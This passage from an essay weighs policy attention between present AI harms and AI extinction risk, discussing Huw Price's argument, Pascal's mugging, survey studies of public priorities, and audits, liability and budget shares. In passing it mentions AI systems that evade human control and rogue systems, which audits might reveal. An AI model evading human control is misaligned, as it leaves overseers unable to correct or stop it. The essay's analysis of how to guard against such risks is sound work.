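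The best reply is that people may never agree on the size of the risk. When Koçak and colleagues analyzed podcast guests' arguments, some guests rejected the idea of giving AI doom a probability, so more forecasts would not persuade them. A legislature has to plan its calendar in the meantime. If the crowding-out rate is close to zero, the legislature can act on both kinds of danger without settling the argument. The rate is therefore most useful to know when people can't agree on the risks.

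In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Wrongly dismissing that risk could kill everyone, so people who want to set it aside need a much stronger case than people who want to study it. Criminal courts likewise put a heavier burden of proof on the prosecution, because a wrongful conviction does so much harm.

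Price makes a good case for studying the risk, but not for putting it first. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, far fewer than many ordinary dangers cause each year. Unless future generations count for a lot, a risk that small would deserve some researchers' time but not a large share of a government's. Many other dangers would also meet Price's standard for study, so that standard can't rank them. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that people working on short-term and long-term risks from AI cooperate.

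Critics reply that speculative probabilities can justify almost any claim on attention. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, but if it is one in a million, the number is 8,000. We have no record of similar events from which to estimate the probability, so the ranking depends largely on which figure someone chooses. Counting all future generations makes the stakes so large that even a risk with a tiny probability could come first. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an enormous but very improbable reward.

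*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that progress in AI may have made extinction more likely, but argues that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. For example, people who misuse AI could cause the harms we fear from a rogue system much sooner than such a system could. Attention might also do the most good outside AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about an AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

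Price answers that we have to use rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had a large trial to show what the risk really was, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price also thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from a forecasting tournament of a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century.

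A 3% probability is too large to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, so the critics are right to distrust rankings that depend on it. Their argument is weaker if they conclude that the risk should get no attention, since that treats the probability as zero without better evidence. A reasonable compromise is to give a poorly understood danger enough attention to improve the estimate, and more only if the risk still looks large.

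### How likely extinction must be to come first

Most people set a much higher bar than Price does, although they were answering a different question. In a January 2023 experiment reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 Americans gave the minimum chance of extinction this century that would make preventing it the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer in the control group was 20%.

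The other participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, so thinking about the city first roughly halved the chance they required. But someone who counted every life equally and required a 16% chance for the city would require only 0.002% for the whole world, which has about 8,000 times as many people.

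The lower bar did not change people's priorities. Participants also compared preventing extinction with each of five other causes, such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other cause) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 among those who had thought about the city, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

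In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues studied another 568 Americans and taught some of them to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. The training cut the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but again did not change priorities, which scored about −0.7 with or without it. The control group scored more than a point lower than the one in January, a far larger difference than either experiment produced between its own groups. In March, people estimated the chance of extinction before stating their priorities, which may have affected their answers.

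Answers also depended on how the question was asked. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But 71% said the risk would have to be higher than they thought it was to deserve that priority, so at least a third contradicted themselves. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, preventing extinction came sixth, between law and order and transport.

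If priorities respond so little to beliefs about probability, a campaign that convinces people extinction is likely may not move it far up their list or push other issues far down. However, these studies asked about extinction from any cause, and most took place before the surge of interest in AI extinction in spring 2023. People may also want to relieve present suffering first for moral reasons, which a better estimate of the risk would not change.

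### Measures that rely less on attention

A measure that reduces several risks at once avoids some of the competition between them. In TIME, Brauner and Chan recommended independent audits of AI companies, since audits have already revealed bias in facial recognition and could reveal systems that evade human control. Saeri and colleagues make a similar case for safeguards built into AI models. One model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so a single safeguard can reduce all of these risks.

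Richards and colleagues go further and suggest that work on present concerns would also counter longer-term existential risks. For example, a flawed AI system in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions without being superintelligent. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, which we have other reasons to correct. They reply that people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

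A measure that addresses two risks is not always the best choice. Suppose again that attention to B is worth twice as much as attention to A, so that an hour spent on a law for A alone is worth 1 and an hour on a law for B alone is worth 2. An hour on a joint law that does 70% as much for A and 40% as much for B is worth 0.7 + 0.8, or 1.5. This is better than the law for A but worse than the law for B. If the joint law did 70% as much for both, the hour would be worth 2.1, more than an hour on either separate law.

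The details of each measure decide how much it does for each danger:

- Incident reporting can reveal small failures before they become large ones. But a rule that covers only catastrophic incidents, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, won't reveal that a hiring program rejects older applicants.
- Audits find what auditors look for. An auditor who tests only for dangerous capabilities will miss discrimination.
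- Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, and victims can sue long after reporters have lost interest. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Compulsory insurance, which Saeri and colleagues also mention, could cover larger losses, but not extinction.

Passing one such measure could also relieve the worry that would have led to more measures. This effect is called the single-action bias, and the evidence for it is thin.

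Permanent bodies can keep working on a danger after news coverage fades, and they help most if they have rules for when to act. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the Olympics changed who received American disaster relief, which would not have happened if relief had depended only on how many people were killed or affected. But a permanent body can still lose part of its remit, as the British AI institute did when it dropped bias from its work. Its managers can also overrule its experts, as *Challenger* engineers' managers did, after pressure from NASA, when the engineers warned against launching in freezing weather. A body that watches for rare disasters therefore needs legal protection for its budget and for staff who bring unwelcome news.

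If each danger had a fixed share of the budget, a new crisis wouldn't draw money away from older dangers. The main drawback is that a government couldn't easily move money to a growing danger. It could instead reserve a minimum for each danger, leave the rest flexible, and review the minimums every few years.

The shares don't need to be exact. If returns diminish logarithmically, the best split gives each danger money in proportion to how much good doubling the effort on it would do. If a doubling does twice as much good for B as for A, B should get two-thirds of the money. Splitting the money equally would then do as much good as the ideal split of a budget 5.5% smaller. Spending everything on one danger is much riskier, because if the estimate is wrong, the other danger has been left with nothing.
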